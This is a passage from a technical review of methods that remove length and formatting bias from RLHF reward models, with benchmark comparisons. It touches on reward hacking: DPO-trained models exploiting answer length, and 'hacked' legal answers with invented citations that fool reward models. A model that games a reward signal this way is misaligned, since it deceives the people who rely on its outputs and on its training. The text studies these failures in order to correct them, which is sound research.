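Shen and colleagues had earlier tried to separate length without measuring it. They trained two reward models together, a main one with 7 billion parameters and a "bias-only" one with 560 million, and multiplied their outputs, a technique called product of experts. They gave the small model a higher learning rate and added random noise to its input to obscure the meaning, so that it would learn only simple patterns such as length and the main model could learn the rest. As with ODIN, reinforcement learning uses only the main model's score.

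This reduced the correlation between reward and length but didn't remove it. For one of the three base models tested, the correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.22. For another, answers averaged 513 tokens before PPO, 689 after PPO with an ordinary reward model, and 586 after PPO with the product of experts. In human ratings, the product-of-experts model had a 57% win rate over the ordinary PPO model, with ties counted as half a win.

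This method's weak point is its assumption that the bias-only model learns only bias. In one test, bias-only models predicted annotators' choices almost as well as the main models did, with 56.4% accuracy against 57.1% at 560 million parameters and 66.7% against 67.5% at 7.1 billion. The larger bias-only model had probably learned a good deal about substance, which the developer would discard along with the model.

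ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, learns separate scores for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity from answers rated on each one. It subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other scores, using the multiple that makes the adjusted score uncorrelated with the verbosity score on a reference dataset. It then combines the scores with weights that depend on the prompt. Suppose the multiple for helpfulness is 0.3. An answer that scores 4.0 for helpfulness and 5 for verbosity drops to 2.5 for helpfulness, below an answer that scores 3.5 and 2 and drops to 2.9. Lamparth and colleagues warn that the right multiple depends on the answers used to calculate it, so the correlation can return once a language model starts writing different answers.

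Dropping the length head, as ODIN does, also gives length the same weight for every request, namely zero. A reward model can instead keep both heads and learn how much length to add back for each prompt x:

r = r_Q + w(x) · r_L

In the February example, the correct answer stays ahead as long as the weight w is below about 0.6. A low weight suits a question about a date, while a request for a detailed tutorial may justify a higher one. Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation (ALBM), a two-head method from 2025, adjusts the weight to the prompt. But it learns the weight from the same annotators' choices, so if they reward padding in tutorials, the model will learn a high weight for tutorials and favor padded answers again.

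Li, Cheng and colleagues compared several of these methods by using each reward model to train two language models with PPO. The table gives average percentage scores on nine tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following.

| Reward model used for training | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3 8B without preference training |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 62.8 | 55.7 |
| Skywork, no length correction | 63.3 | 56.9 |
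| Product of experts | 63.1 | 57.9 |
| ALBM | 63.9 | 57.7 |
| DIR | 66.2 | 59.3 |

The product of experts and ALBM differed from the uncorrected Skywork model by at most one point. DIR did better, but about three quarters of its gain over the starting Llama 3.1 model came from one test, TriviaQA, where the score rose from 32.6% to 55.9%. On a reading comprehension test, DIR's score fell from 66.5% to 62.0%.

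This comparison left out ODIN, and its results can't be compared with ODIN's own because the ODIN experiments evaluated many models with similar response lengths on open-ended prompts. The table covers one model per method on tests that mostly have known answers, where a correction can look useless even if people would prefer the shorter answers it produces.

### What a split has to assume

A list of which answers won is not enough to separate quality from length. *ODIN* cites a proof that a model can't learn to separate the factors behind its data without either supervision or assumptions about the model and the data. ODIN has supervision for length, because a program can count tokens, but none for quality. Its "quality" score is whatever helps predict the annotators' choices after the length loss is applied.

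Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, assume that hidden factors generate every text, some related to a measurable bias S, such as length, and the rest independent of it. They prove that a model can recover the independent factors as a group if the text determines all the hidden factors and changing S has a rich enough effect on the factors related to it. Their method, CARD, first trains a network to compress each text into two groups of numbers and reconstruct the text from them, while keeping one group independent of S. It then trains a reward model on that group alone.

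The method guarantees independence from S, not quality. Thorough answers tend to be long, so if S is length, the method treats thoroughness as a related factor and discards it. Ng and colleagues didn't test length, and their experiments avoided this problem by using biases that had little to do with quality. When the phrase "Yes, you are right." became a less reliable sign of a correct answer than it had been in training, CARD's accuracy never fell below 63%, while an ordinary reward model's fell to 47%.

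They also consider the case where nobody has measured the bias. If each annotator responds to a different mix of factors, a model can recover the factors that all of them share. These are the right factors only if every annotator responds to everything that matters and no irrelevant factor influences all of them. The second condition is doubtful for length. If every annotator is somewhat impressed by long answers, the method will treat length as part of quality, and Ng and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish a bias shared by everyone from a genuine reason.

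The OpenAssistant annotators preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs, so a reward model that chose it only half the time would have to disagree with them on at least 16% of pairs. The labels alone can't show whether those disagreements would correct a preference for length itself or penalise answers that contained more of what people needed. Pairs that differ only in length could help settle this and can also be added to the training data.

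Better test scores on a fixed set of answers may not show whether the quality head will improve a language model. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same reward model and correction can improve one language model and make another worse, even with identical results on such a set, depending on the answers each produced before training. A developer therefore has to optimise a language model with the quality head, then check whether its answers are still complete and correct and whether another feature has replaced length.

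## Changing the training data so that style stops predicting the label

ODIN and similar methods leave the annotators' choices unchanged and split the reward learned from them. A developer can also change the training pairs before training the reward model. If longer answers win no more often than shorter ones in those pairs, the model can no longer lower its training loss by counting words.

### Why more of the same data doesn't help

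If the preferred answer is longer in 80% of pairs, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens and ignoring the prompt (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, *RRM*, 2024).

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which style gains weight during preference training. Preferred answers may have more of a style feature on average, or the feature may accompany differences in substance and be credited with part of their effect. Both are properties of the data source, so collecting more pairs from the same source wouldn't change them.

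### Balancing 100 pairs

Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs, and the preferred answer is longer in 70 of them. A reward model whose only input was length would give the longer answer a bonus of ln(70/30), or about 0.85. The developer can bring this bonus to zero by making the longer answer the winner in 50% of the data. One way is to delete 40 of the 70 pairs at random, which leaves 30 longer winners among 60 pairs. The developer can also keep all 70 and count each one as 3/7 of a pair, or add 40 pairs in which the shorter answer wins, so that the longer answer wins 70 out of 140.

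Whether this helps depends on why the longer answers won. Suppose the annotators paid no attention to length. In 42 pairs the two answers were equally good, and the longer one won half the time. In the other 58 one answer was better, usually the longer one, because it included steps that the reader needed. Deleting 40 pairs at random then has this effect:

| | Longer preferred, before | Shorter preferred, before | Longer preferred, after | Shorter preferred, after |
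|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer better | 49 | 9 | 21 | 9 |
| Equally good | 21 | 21 | 9 | 21 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The dataset has lost more than half of the pairs showing that the extra steps were worth having. Among equally good answers, the shorter one now wins 70% of the time, so a reward model that measures quality correctly will also learn a length penalty of 0.85 that no annotator wanted. The same deletion would have been correct if the two answers in every pair had been equally good and the annotators had just liked long answers. The developer can't tell these cases apart by counting wins, because the longer answer wins 70 of the 100 pairs in both.

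A safer method is to add ties, which pair two answers that have the same substance but differ in style, and count each as the winner half the time. Adding ties to the data in the table would leave the 49 informative pairs unchanged and wouldn't create a length penalty. If the annotators did favour length, ties would dilute the bias without reversing it. With 100 ties, the longer answer's share of wins falls from 70% to 60% and the length bonus from 0.85 to 0.41. With 300, they fall to 55% and 0.20.

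However, someone has to produce a second version with the same substance, and labelling the pair a tie is itself a judgment about how much style is worth. For example, if a table and a paragraph compare the same four phone contracts, labelling them a tie teaches the reward model that the table format adds no value.

Ties also make training longer, so Moya and colleagues looked for the most useful ones. In their analysis of DPO, a tie affects training only if the model currently gives its two versions different implicit rewards. The effect is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the difference, so a tie with a difference of 2 has nearly eight times the effect of one with a difference of 0.2. The developer can therefore score all the candidate ties and keep those with the largest differences. In experiments that included large language models, selected ties reduced reliance on style about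 as much as a larger number of random ones. The theory behind this selection method assumes that the ties vary in style much as the original pairs do, and that they have little total weight in training.

### RRM: answers borrowed from other prompts

RRM ("robust reward model") creates new comparisons without rewriting any answers. For each prompt, it borrows two pairs of answers from other prompts chosen at random. In eight of the new comparisons, one of the prompt's own answers is labeled better than a borrowed one. In another six, two borrowed answers are labeled a tie.

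For the question about February 1900, a borrowed answer might be a long pancake recipe with bold headings. Both the one-line "28" and the wrong answer, 29, beat it. Every answer in the dataset is as likely to win one of these comparisons as to lose one, so the winner is longer about half the time. If eight such pairs were added for each of the 100 original ones, the longer answer would win 470 of the 900 comparisons, or 52%.

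Liu, Xiong and colleagues added only pairs that an ordinary reward model ranked clearly wrong or ranked with low confidence, which expanded their dataset from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. The preferred answer was longer in about 60% of the original pairs, and the expanded dataset was much closer to an even split.

The method assumes that even a rejected answer is an acceptable reply to its own prompt, and that unwanted features depend only on the answers, not the prompt. Liu, Xiong and colleagues offer a proof that style has no effect on the label under these assumptions. But a reward model could fit all the new pairs by checking the topic first, and still prefer the longer answer whenever both are on topic. That would preserve the bias in the comparisons that matter. Ng and colleagues note more broadly that data augmentation often works in practice but may lack formal guarantees.

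The experiments are more persuasive than the proof. This table shows accuracy on RewardBench for two reward models based on Gemma 2 9B:

| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.8% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 94.6% | 80.6% |
| RRM | 96.5% | 65.6% | 83.9% | 90.6% | 84.2% |

The researchers suggest that style matters less in maths and coding, which make up the Reasoning category. That could explain why accuracy didn't rise there, but not why it fell by four points. Learning to reject off-topic answers, such as pancake recipes, probably doesn't help a model find a mistake in a calculation.

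They also used several reward models to label answers for DPO training and tested the resulting language models on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench:

| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Characters per answer | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 | 7.27 |
| ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 | 8.39 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 | 8.31 |
| RRM without ties | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 | 8.44 |

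RRM improved the raw win rate while shortening the answers, so its gain doesn't depend on the length correction. The ties made almost no difference, which suggests the benefit came from the pairs in which the on-topic answer wins.

In another test, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred answers before training. Best-of-n selection then picked answers containing the phrase less often with RRM than with an ordinary reward model. The method therefore gave some protection against this bias without using any information about it.

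### Crome: changing one quality at a time

An off-topic answer is easy to reject, so RRM's added pairs teach little about how to compare two serious attempts. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called Crome. Crome uses a language model to list the attributes that should determine quality, such as factuality and relevance, and then to rewrite an answer to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The better version is labeled as preferred.

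Such rewrites can still introduce a style difference. For example, correcting "29" to "28, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400" also makes the answer longer. Crome therefore places the same two answers under an unrelated question, such as one about pancakes, and labels them a tie. The two answers still differ in length, but length no longer predicts a winner. Crome also makes ties from the original pairs in this way.

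These ties differ from the same-substance pairs described earlier because neither answer is useful for the new question. Nobody has to list the style features to be neutralised, but, as with RRM, a reward model might learn to ignore length only when both answers are off topic.

Crome assumes that the listed attributes completely determine an answer's true quality, so that style never matters once they are fixed. If the language model doesn't list "easy to scan", for example, Crome won't design any training pairs to reward it. The method also relies on that model to make the intended change and little else.

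On RewardBench, Crome improved average accuracy by up to 5.4 points over the other methods tested, with gains of up to 13.2 points on safety and 7.2 on reasoning. RRM had lost accuracy on reasoning, so training on pairs that differ in correctness may work better for reasoning than training on off-topic pairs, though the results come from separate experiments. Crome also improved best-of-n selection at every n tested. *Patterning in Practice* points out that Crome's developers didn't evaluate it on RM-Bench, so the gains don't show how much length or formatting bias Crome removed.

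### Patterning: changing how much each pair counts

Patterning keeps the existing pairs and gives each one a weight. In September 2026, *Patterning in Practice* applied it to a Gemma 2 9B reward model trained on 74,508 preference pairs. After ordinary training, the researchers sampled many slightly altered copies of the model's parameters that still fitted the data well. They then compared each copy's loss on every training pair with its loss on RM-Bench, which pits right and wrong answers against each other in matched and mismatched styles. If copies that fit a particular pair well also do well on the Hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy. The measure of this effect is the pair's susceptibility:

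χ = −Cov(benchmark loss, pair's loss − average training loss)

A negative value means that giving the pair more weight should lower the benchmark loss. The researchers specified how they wanted the benchmark losses to change, then solved for the smallest overall change in the weights that should produce that result. They mainly aimed to lower the loss on Normal and Hard comparisons and raise it on Easy ones, because a preference for elaborate style inflates Easy scores. About 5% of the pairs got negative weights, and for these the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

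They then retrained the reward model on the weighted data. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

| Training weights | RM-Bench Easy | RM-Bench Normal | RM-Bench Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Main target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Main target, with refusal pairs reset | 76.7% | 70.7% | 57.0% | 76.0% |
| Separate targets for five task types | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

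The main target raised Hard accuracy by 14.2 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 14.0. In the simple model used earlier for RM-Bench, the weight on style fell from 1.13 to 0.38 and the weight on correctness from 0.88 to 0.81. So the reward model lost most of its preference for elaborate answers but did not get better at recognising correct ones. Hard accuracy more than doubled on chat prompts, from 29.9% to 65.9%, but barely changed on coding prompts.

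The worst side effect was on harmless requests that sound alarming. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% when the right answer, a helpful reply, had the more elaborate style. The researchers traced much of this to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer had beaten a short refusal. In one pair, the refused request was for a scene in which two characters put out a campfire. Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27 and reversed more than a quarter of them. Resetting their weights to 1 reduced the loss from 44.1 points to 13.3 and preserved the gain on Hard.

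The extra length in these examples is deserved, as it is in 49 of the 100 pairs in the table. The full answers were longer because they did what the user asked.

A cruder method that weighted pairs by their length difference alone did much worse. In a single run, it lowered Easy accuracy to 46.3%, raised Hard accuracy to 72.0%, and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 9.4 points. The researchers matched its strength to patterning's and didn't tune it, so a weaker weighting might do better.

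The weights also worked for other models in the same family. Reused without recalculation, they raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B, so they seem to depend partly on the model that produced them.

RM-Bench was both the target and the main test, so some improvement on it was to be expected. Accuracy fell slightly on RewardBench 2, which is a more independent check, although the researchers also consulted it when choosing their settings. SteerRM, which changes a finished reward model without retraining it, gained up to 13.2 points on Hard.

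### Length-regularised DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to repair, but a developer can change how its loss treats each pair. To the usual RLHF objective, Park and colleagues add a penalty of α for every token in the answer. Under this objective, the reward that explains the annotators' choices becomes

r = β log(π / π_ref) + α · length + a constant for each prompt

where π is the probability the trained model gives the answer and π_ref is the starting model's. The first term is DPO's implicit reward. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

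−log σ(Δ + α(length of preferred − length of rejected))

where Δ is the difference in implicit reward between the two answers.

The new term accounts for part of each choice before training changes the language model. With α = 0.01, 20 extra tokens add 0.2 to an answer's log-odds of winning, which alone gives it a 55% chance. If annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, the length term accounts for that preference and Δ can stay at zero. The term resembles ODIN's length head, except that the developer fixes its size in advance.

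It also changes the weights of the pairs. At the start of training, Δ is zero and ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With the new term and α = 0.01, a pair's weight is 0.27 if the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. If 70 of 100 preferred answers are 100 tokens longer and the rest are 100 tokens shorter, the two groups nearly balance, with total weights of about 19 and 22.

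Park and colleagues tested this on Pythia 2.8B, a small model, using Anthropic's conversations and a set of Reddit summaries. The regularised models wrote answers only slightly longer than the starting model's. Among models with similar answer lengths, the regularised ones had win rates up to 20% higher on the conversations and 15% higher on the summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. Without matching for length, the differences in win rate were not statistically significant.

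The training curves suggest why removing the reward for length might help. Ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the data, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the starting model's. The regularised model kept improving over two full passes and finished with a higher win rate and answers about half as long. Park and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO exploits length quickly and then fails to learn more complex features.

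However, the correction was incomplete. The implicit rewards had little or no positive relationship with length on the training data, but length still explained 30–46% of the variation in implicit reward on the trained models' own answers, even with regularisation.

Later work discusses length-regularised DPO but doesn't settle how well it performs. Liu, Xiong and colleagues object that α is one more setting to tune and that the penalty covers only length, but they didn't test the method. Moya and colleagues regard changes to the loss and the data as complementary, so a developer could use length-regularised DPO and also add ties to the training data to address formatting.

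### When each method is practical

Balancing by length takes little work, but a developer should first have someone identify the pairs in a sample whose answers are equally good. If the longer answer wins about half of those pairs, balancing will do harm. Labeling pairs as ties suits features that a program can change safely, such as markdown, if the developer is willing to give the feature no credit.

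RRM is a reasonable choice when the biases are unknown and the prompts cover many subjects. It wouldn't suit a dataset made up only of questions about leap years, because an answer borrowed from another prompt might also be correct. It also more than tripled the number of training pairs in the original experiment. Its score on Reasoning dropped, so it's worth checking maths and code separately. Crome is better suited to data where small differences in correctness matter, if a language model can make the rewrites reliably and someone can check them.

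Patterning requires a benchmark that already measures the bias. Calculating the weights for the 9-billion-parameter model took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, not counting retraining. That much compute is hard to justify for one small reward model, but more reasonable for a developer who will train several models of the same family on the same data.

Length-regularised DPO is the easiest option for a team that trains without a reward model, since it adds one term to the loss. It applies the same per-token penalty to a proof as to a birthday message, so it works best when all requests call for answers of similar length, as in summarisation.

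## Correcting a finished reward model

Many developers use a reward model that someone else trained. They may not have its training data, and fully retraining the model is a lot of work just to remove a preference for bold text. They can instead adjust each score after the model produces it, or change a small part of the model. Both methods take little computing, but developers have to decide how strong the correction should be, and a strong one can turn a preference for long answers into a preference for short ones.

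### Subtracting the usual reward for a given length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat every score as the sum of two parts:

reward = calibrated reward + bias(length)

To estimate the bias at some length, they take a large set of scored answers and average the scores of those that are about that long. Subtracting this average from an answer's reward leaves the calibrated reward. Suppose a reward model scores three answers to the question about February 1900:

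| Answer | Tokens | Reward | Average at that length | Calibrated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28, with the rule | 20 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 28, with the rule and the division worked out | 40 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 29, with a heading, bold type and a list | 80 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.2 |

The wrong answer drops from first place to last because its reward was barely higher than the reward the model gives any 80-token answer.

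A plain average depends on how wide a range of lengths it covers. Huang and colleagues therefore prefer locally weighted regression, which fits a line through the neighbouring answers, giving more weight to the closest and less to outliers. When they used the plain average to correct the implicit rewards of Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, a model trained with DPO, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 49.9%.

The method assumes that true quality is unrelated to length across the set of answers. If the longer answers are better, the correction removes reward they deserve. Huang and colleagues accept that the assumption can fail for some kinds of request, so they multiply the subtracted amount by a constant, γ. In the example, γ = 0.5 leaves the wrong answer in second place, while γ = 2 puts the 20-token answer above the one that shows its working.

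On RewardBench, the regression raised the accuracy of 33 reward models by an average of 2.7 to 3.0 points, depending on its settings. The average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. However, the shorter answer is correct in 60% of RewardBench pairs, so almost any change that makes a model favour short answers will raise its accuracy there. The best value of γ was 1.4, more than is needed to remove the correlation. Applying the same method to a count of headings, lists and bold phrases raised accuracy by 1.9 points.

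A common alternative is to deduct a fixed amount, such as 0.001, for every character. Reward models use very different scales, so the same deduction can overwhelm one model's scores and barely change another's. Calibration adapts to the scale and to the direction of the bias. The direction matters because some recent reward models penalise long answers, and a fixed deduction would make them worse. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models on school maths questions, comparing a wrong answer with a correct one that was either of similar length or more than twice as long. An older model favoured the long correct answers, but several newer ones, trained on data curated to prevent length bias, were less likely to prefer a correct answer when it was long.

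The same paper objects that calibration pools answers to every prompt when it computes the average at each length, while best-of-n selection compares answers to a single prompt. As with ODIN's quality head, pooling can hide a preference for the longer of two answers to the same prompt, and calibration will then correct too little. If pooling instead exaggerates that preference, calibration will correct too much.

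### When a correction goes too far

Shinoda and colleagues applied both length corrections to two reward models and tested the corrected models on RM-Bench. In this benchmark, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in Hard pairs, the right answer has it in Easy pairs, and the styles match in Normal pairs.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% |
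| GRM | Fixed penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% |
| GRM | Calibration | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX | Fixed penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
| FsfairX | Calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |

Shinoda and colleagues treat the lower Easy scores as a drawback of calibration. That seems too harsh for GRM, whose Easy score was high partly because the right answers looked better. After calibration its three scores are nearly equal, as they should be for a model unaffected by style. FsfairX, however, is now biased toward plain answers. The same method produced both results, so a developer can't rely on one setting for every reward model. It would be safer to try several values of γ on pairs with matched content and choose the one that brings the Easy and Hard scores closest together.

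Huang and colleagues also tested calibrated rewards in training. For each of about 60,000 prompts, they used the calibrated rewards to pick the best and worst of five answers sampled by another team, then trained language models on these pairs with DPO. They tried every combination of two language models and two reward models. Compared with the original rewards, calibration raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by 7 to 10 points in all four combinations and shortened the answers by 15–24%.

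In a similar experiment by Shinoda and colleagues, the length-controlled win rate again rose in all four combinations, by 1 to 5 points, but the raw win rate fell in three of them. It fell most, from 58.6% to 51.3%, for a Gemma model trained with FsfairX's rewards. That model's answers shrank from 1,931 characters to 1,522, almost their length before DPO. The AlpacaEval judge is biased toward long answers, so shorter ones should win less often, but the overcorrection on RM-Bench suggests that the answers may also have lost useful material.

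### SteerRM: switching off formatting features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to represent a language model's internal activations as a long list of feature values, nearly all zero for any given input, and to rebuild the activations from that list. Many features match something a person can recognise, such as the double asterisks that mark bold text.

SteerRM uses public autoencoders that other researchers trained on Llama 3.1. To find the formatting features, Sun and colleagues feed a reward model their 500 pairs of answers, where each pair has the same words in markdown and in plain text. They look for features that are much more active on the markdown version, consistently across pairs, and keep the top ten. They search only the first 10 of the model's 32 layers, because in later layers the autoencoders no longer reconstruct the reward model's activations accurately. Most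 of the leading candidates were in layers 1 to 3.

When the reward model scores an answer, SteerRM sets those ten features to zero and passes the rebuilt activations to the next layer. The model's weights don't change. The rebuilding is imperfect, so it can shift a reward even when no feature is set to zero, though some of that shift cancels out when two answers are compared.

Across six reward models based on Llama 3.1, Hard accuracy rose by 3.4 to 10.3 points, with an average of 7.3. Easy accuracy fell by an average of 5.1 points. Normal accuracy fell by only 1.0 on average, so the models judged equally formatted answers almost as well as before. A smaller reward model based on Gemma gave similar results. The average gap between Easy and Hard accuracy shrank from 42 points to 30, so much of the bias remained. That isn't surprising, since SteerRM targets only markdown and RM-Bench also varies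 length.

The number of features switched off controls the strength of the correction. As Sun and colleagues increased it from 5 to 50 on one Skywork model, the Easy and Hard scores moved closer together while Normal accuracy stayed between 74.0% and 74.9%. Overall accuracy was best at 30 features and then fell slightly, as the additional features had less to do with formatting. Even a clear formatting feature can carry some content. One selected feature responds to headings and code blocks typical of software documentation, so switching it off could affect how the model judges an answer about code.

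The features also have to suit the reward model. Sun and colleagues took the ten features found on the Skywork model and switched them off in Tulu, another reward model with the same base. Hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but Easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and Normal accuracy from 73.8% to 63.4%. The drop on Normal pairs is the worrying one, because style favors neither answer in those pairs. Switching off ten features chosen for Tulu itself had lowered Normal accuracy by only 0.2 points.

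On the Skywork model, features found with 100 pairs raised the Hard score by only 1.4 points, compared with 9.2 points for 500 pairs, although Sun and colleagues say that 100 are enough to find usable features. Features identified on RM-Bench's own answers raised this model's score by 13.2 points, but that gain is weaker evidence of how well the correction would work on new data.

The method also worked on politeness. Adding phrases such as "glad to help" to wrong answers lowered the Skywork model's accuracy on 200 maths and coding pairs from 65.5% to 61.0%, and switching off politeness features raised it to 66.0%. The correction required a new set of pairs that differed only in politeness. Sun and colleagues tested SteerRM on benchmarks but did not report training a language model with the corrected rewards.

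### CIRM: holding neurons at their usual value

Shinoda and colleagues propose CIRM, which works on single neurons and needs no autoencoder. It covers five biases: length, paragraph breaks, overlap with the question's wording, exclamation marks and bold text. For each bias, a program measures the feature in answers from 500 RewardBench examples and correlates it with each neuron's activation. CIRM selects the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations. During scoring, it fixes each selected neuron's activation at its median from the 500 examples.

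This is meant to estimate a controlled direct effect by holding the selected neurons, which act as the mediator, at a fixed value. The accuracy of the estimate depends on which neurons are selected. A neuron whose activation varies with length may also respond to completeness, in which case fixing its value removes both signals.

The researchers chose the number of neurons by trying 100 combinations on the same 500 examples. The best combination changed 1.7% of the neurons in GRM but fewer than 0.1% of those in FsfairX. On RM-Bench the effects were tiny:

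| Reward model | Change on Easy | Change on Normal | Change on Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | −0.5 | +0.4 | +1.9 |
| FsfairX | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 |

Shinoda and colleagues present CIRM as a way to reduce bias without the usual trade-off. But the trade-off in these figures may be small simply because CIRM changed little.

The training results are more encouraging. CIRM raised the length-controlled win rate in all four combinations of language model and reward model, by 0.4 to 4.4 points, and the raw win rate in three. Calibration raised the raw win rate in only one of the four, by 0.1 points. With CIRM, accuracy on TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods, rose by up to one point in three combinations and fell slightly in the other.

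Why this worked with FsfairX is unclear. CIRM did not make the labels less biased towards length, since the share of training pairs in which the longer answer was preferred went from 63.2% to 63.4%. The published tables give no margins of error, so some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. In one combination, leaving out the correction for overlap raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.5 points, while leaving out any of the other four corrections lowered it by 1.1 to 2.4 points.

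### HARVE: editing the last step

Like ODIN, most reward models end in a linear head, which computes a weighted sum of h, the numbers that represent the prompt and answer. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) changes only those weights.

They are after a wider class of faults than formatting. Their examples pair a good answer to a legal or compliance question with a "hacked" one of nearly the same length and structure, which might cite invented cases or leave out part of a legal test. For each reward model, they pick the three or four kinds of fault it handles worst and keep the training pairs in which it scored the hacked answer higher. The average difference in h between the hacked and good answers gives one direction for each kind of fault. HARVE then reduces the part of the reward head's weights, w, that lies along those directions:

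new w = w − α · (part of w along the directions)

Suppose h has just two numbers, one for an air of legal authority and one for everything else, and their weights are 2 and 1. HARVE removes the authority direction:

| Answer | Authority | Everything else | Original reward | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no citations | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Correct, real citations | 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
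| Wrong, invented citations | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | −1 |

With α = 1, the wrong answer drops to last place, but real citations no longer raise an answer's score, and with α = 1.5 they lower it. Liu, Bo and colleagues chose α separately for eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, and the values ranged from 1.1 to 2.5. Because every value was above 1, all eight edited models penalise whatever lies along the chosen directions.

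On the faults it targeted, the edit raised the proportion of pairs in which the good answer scored higher from 62% to 86%, averaged across the models. (The paper's summary reports a gain of 21.1 points, but the figures in its table give 24.) Fine-tuning on the same examples mixed with ordinary preference data helped much less. On the other faults, five models improved and three got worse by at most 1.9 points, although the paper reports that all eight improved.

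The results are weaker for removing the effect of style. The edited models scored about one point lower on average in the benchmark's category of polished answers that hide an error. On RM-Bench's Hard pairs, the average gain is 5.3 points in the table but 2.4 in the summary. About half of the 5.3 points comes from one model, RM-Mistral, which gained 20.7. The researchers also looked at RM-Bench when choosing α, so it isn't an independent test.

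More importantly, they report scores only for the Hard pairs. Without the Normal scores, readers can't tell how well the edited models compare answers with equal formatting. A higher Hard score could also just mean a new preference for plain answers, as with FsfairX after calibration, and the Easy scores are needed to rule that out. Liu, Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study the use of the edited models in training.

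*One Bias After Another* uses almost the same operation but describes it differently. It subtracts the part of h that lies along an unwanted direction and leaves the head unchanged. When the head is a weighted sum, this gives exactly the same reward as HARVE with α = 1. For length, the paper finds the direction by comparing long and short correct answers to the same question. Removing it narrowed the accuracy gap between long and short correct answers, both in the older model that favoured length and in the newer ones that penalised it, with no significant loss on RewardBench 2. The method didn't work well on flattery or on a preference for particular models' writing styles, evidently because a single direction doesn't capture them.

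That success shows that this kind of correction doesn't always need an autoencoder, though Sun and colleagues call sparse features a prerequisite. When they tried it without an autoencoder, overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60% in all six reward models. But their version subtracted the same fixed amount from every answer, formatted or not, at several layers. *One Bias After Another* removes only as much of the direction as each answer contains, and only at the end. The two papers tested different biases, so they don't show which method is better for markdown.

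### What each method needs

The table gives changes in RM-Bench accuracy in percentage points. Where there are two figures, they are for GRM and FsfairX.

| | Calibration | SteerRM | CIRM | HARVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Scores only | Activations, plus a matching autoencoder | Activations | Final activations and reward head |
| Examples | A few hundred scored answers | About 500 matched pairs | 500 labelled pairs | 157 pairs of good and hacked answers, plus 79 for choosing α |
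| How the bias is specified | A feature a program can count | Pairs that differ only in the feature | Features a program can count | Examples of the fault |
| Hard | +21.3, +30.3 | +7.3 | +1.9, −0.8 | +5.3 |
| Normal | −1.3, −1.6 | −1.0 | +0.4, 0.0 | Not reported |
| Easy | −17.2, −28.8 | −5.1 | −0.5, +0.5 | Not reported |
| Language model trained on the result | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Wherever Hard accuracy rose and the other scores are available, Easy accuracy fell. The main version of retraining on reweighted data in *Patterning in Practice* also lost about as much on Easy as it gained on Hard. Removing a style bonus should produce this trade-off, so a developer shouldn't reject a correction because Easy accuracy fell. The warning signs are a clear fall in Normal accuracy or an Easy score well below the Hard score.

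Someone who can see only a reward model's scores has to use calibration, which also takes the least computation of the four methods. Huang and colleagues corrected 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor. For markdown, an even simpler option is to delete the markup before the reward model scores the answer. SteerRM is more useful for features that a program can't delete, such as politeness, but it requires a published autoencoder for the base model. HARVE suits a developer who has examples of a specific failure but can't name the feature behind it.

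None of the four corrections takes the user's request into account. They treat a table the same way whether or not the user asked for one, so a developer who wants to keep some credit for presentation has to use a weaker correction or apply it only to certain kinds of prompt. Calibration also needs repeating during training, because the average reward at each length is calculated from a particular set of answers, and the language model's answers change as it learns from the corrected scores.

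## Confident tone and perceived correctness

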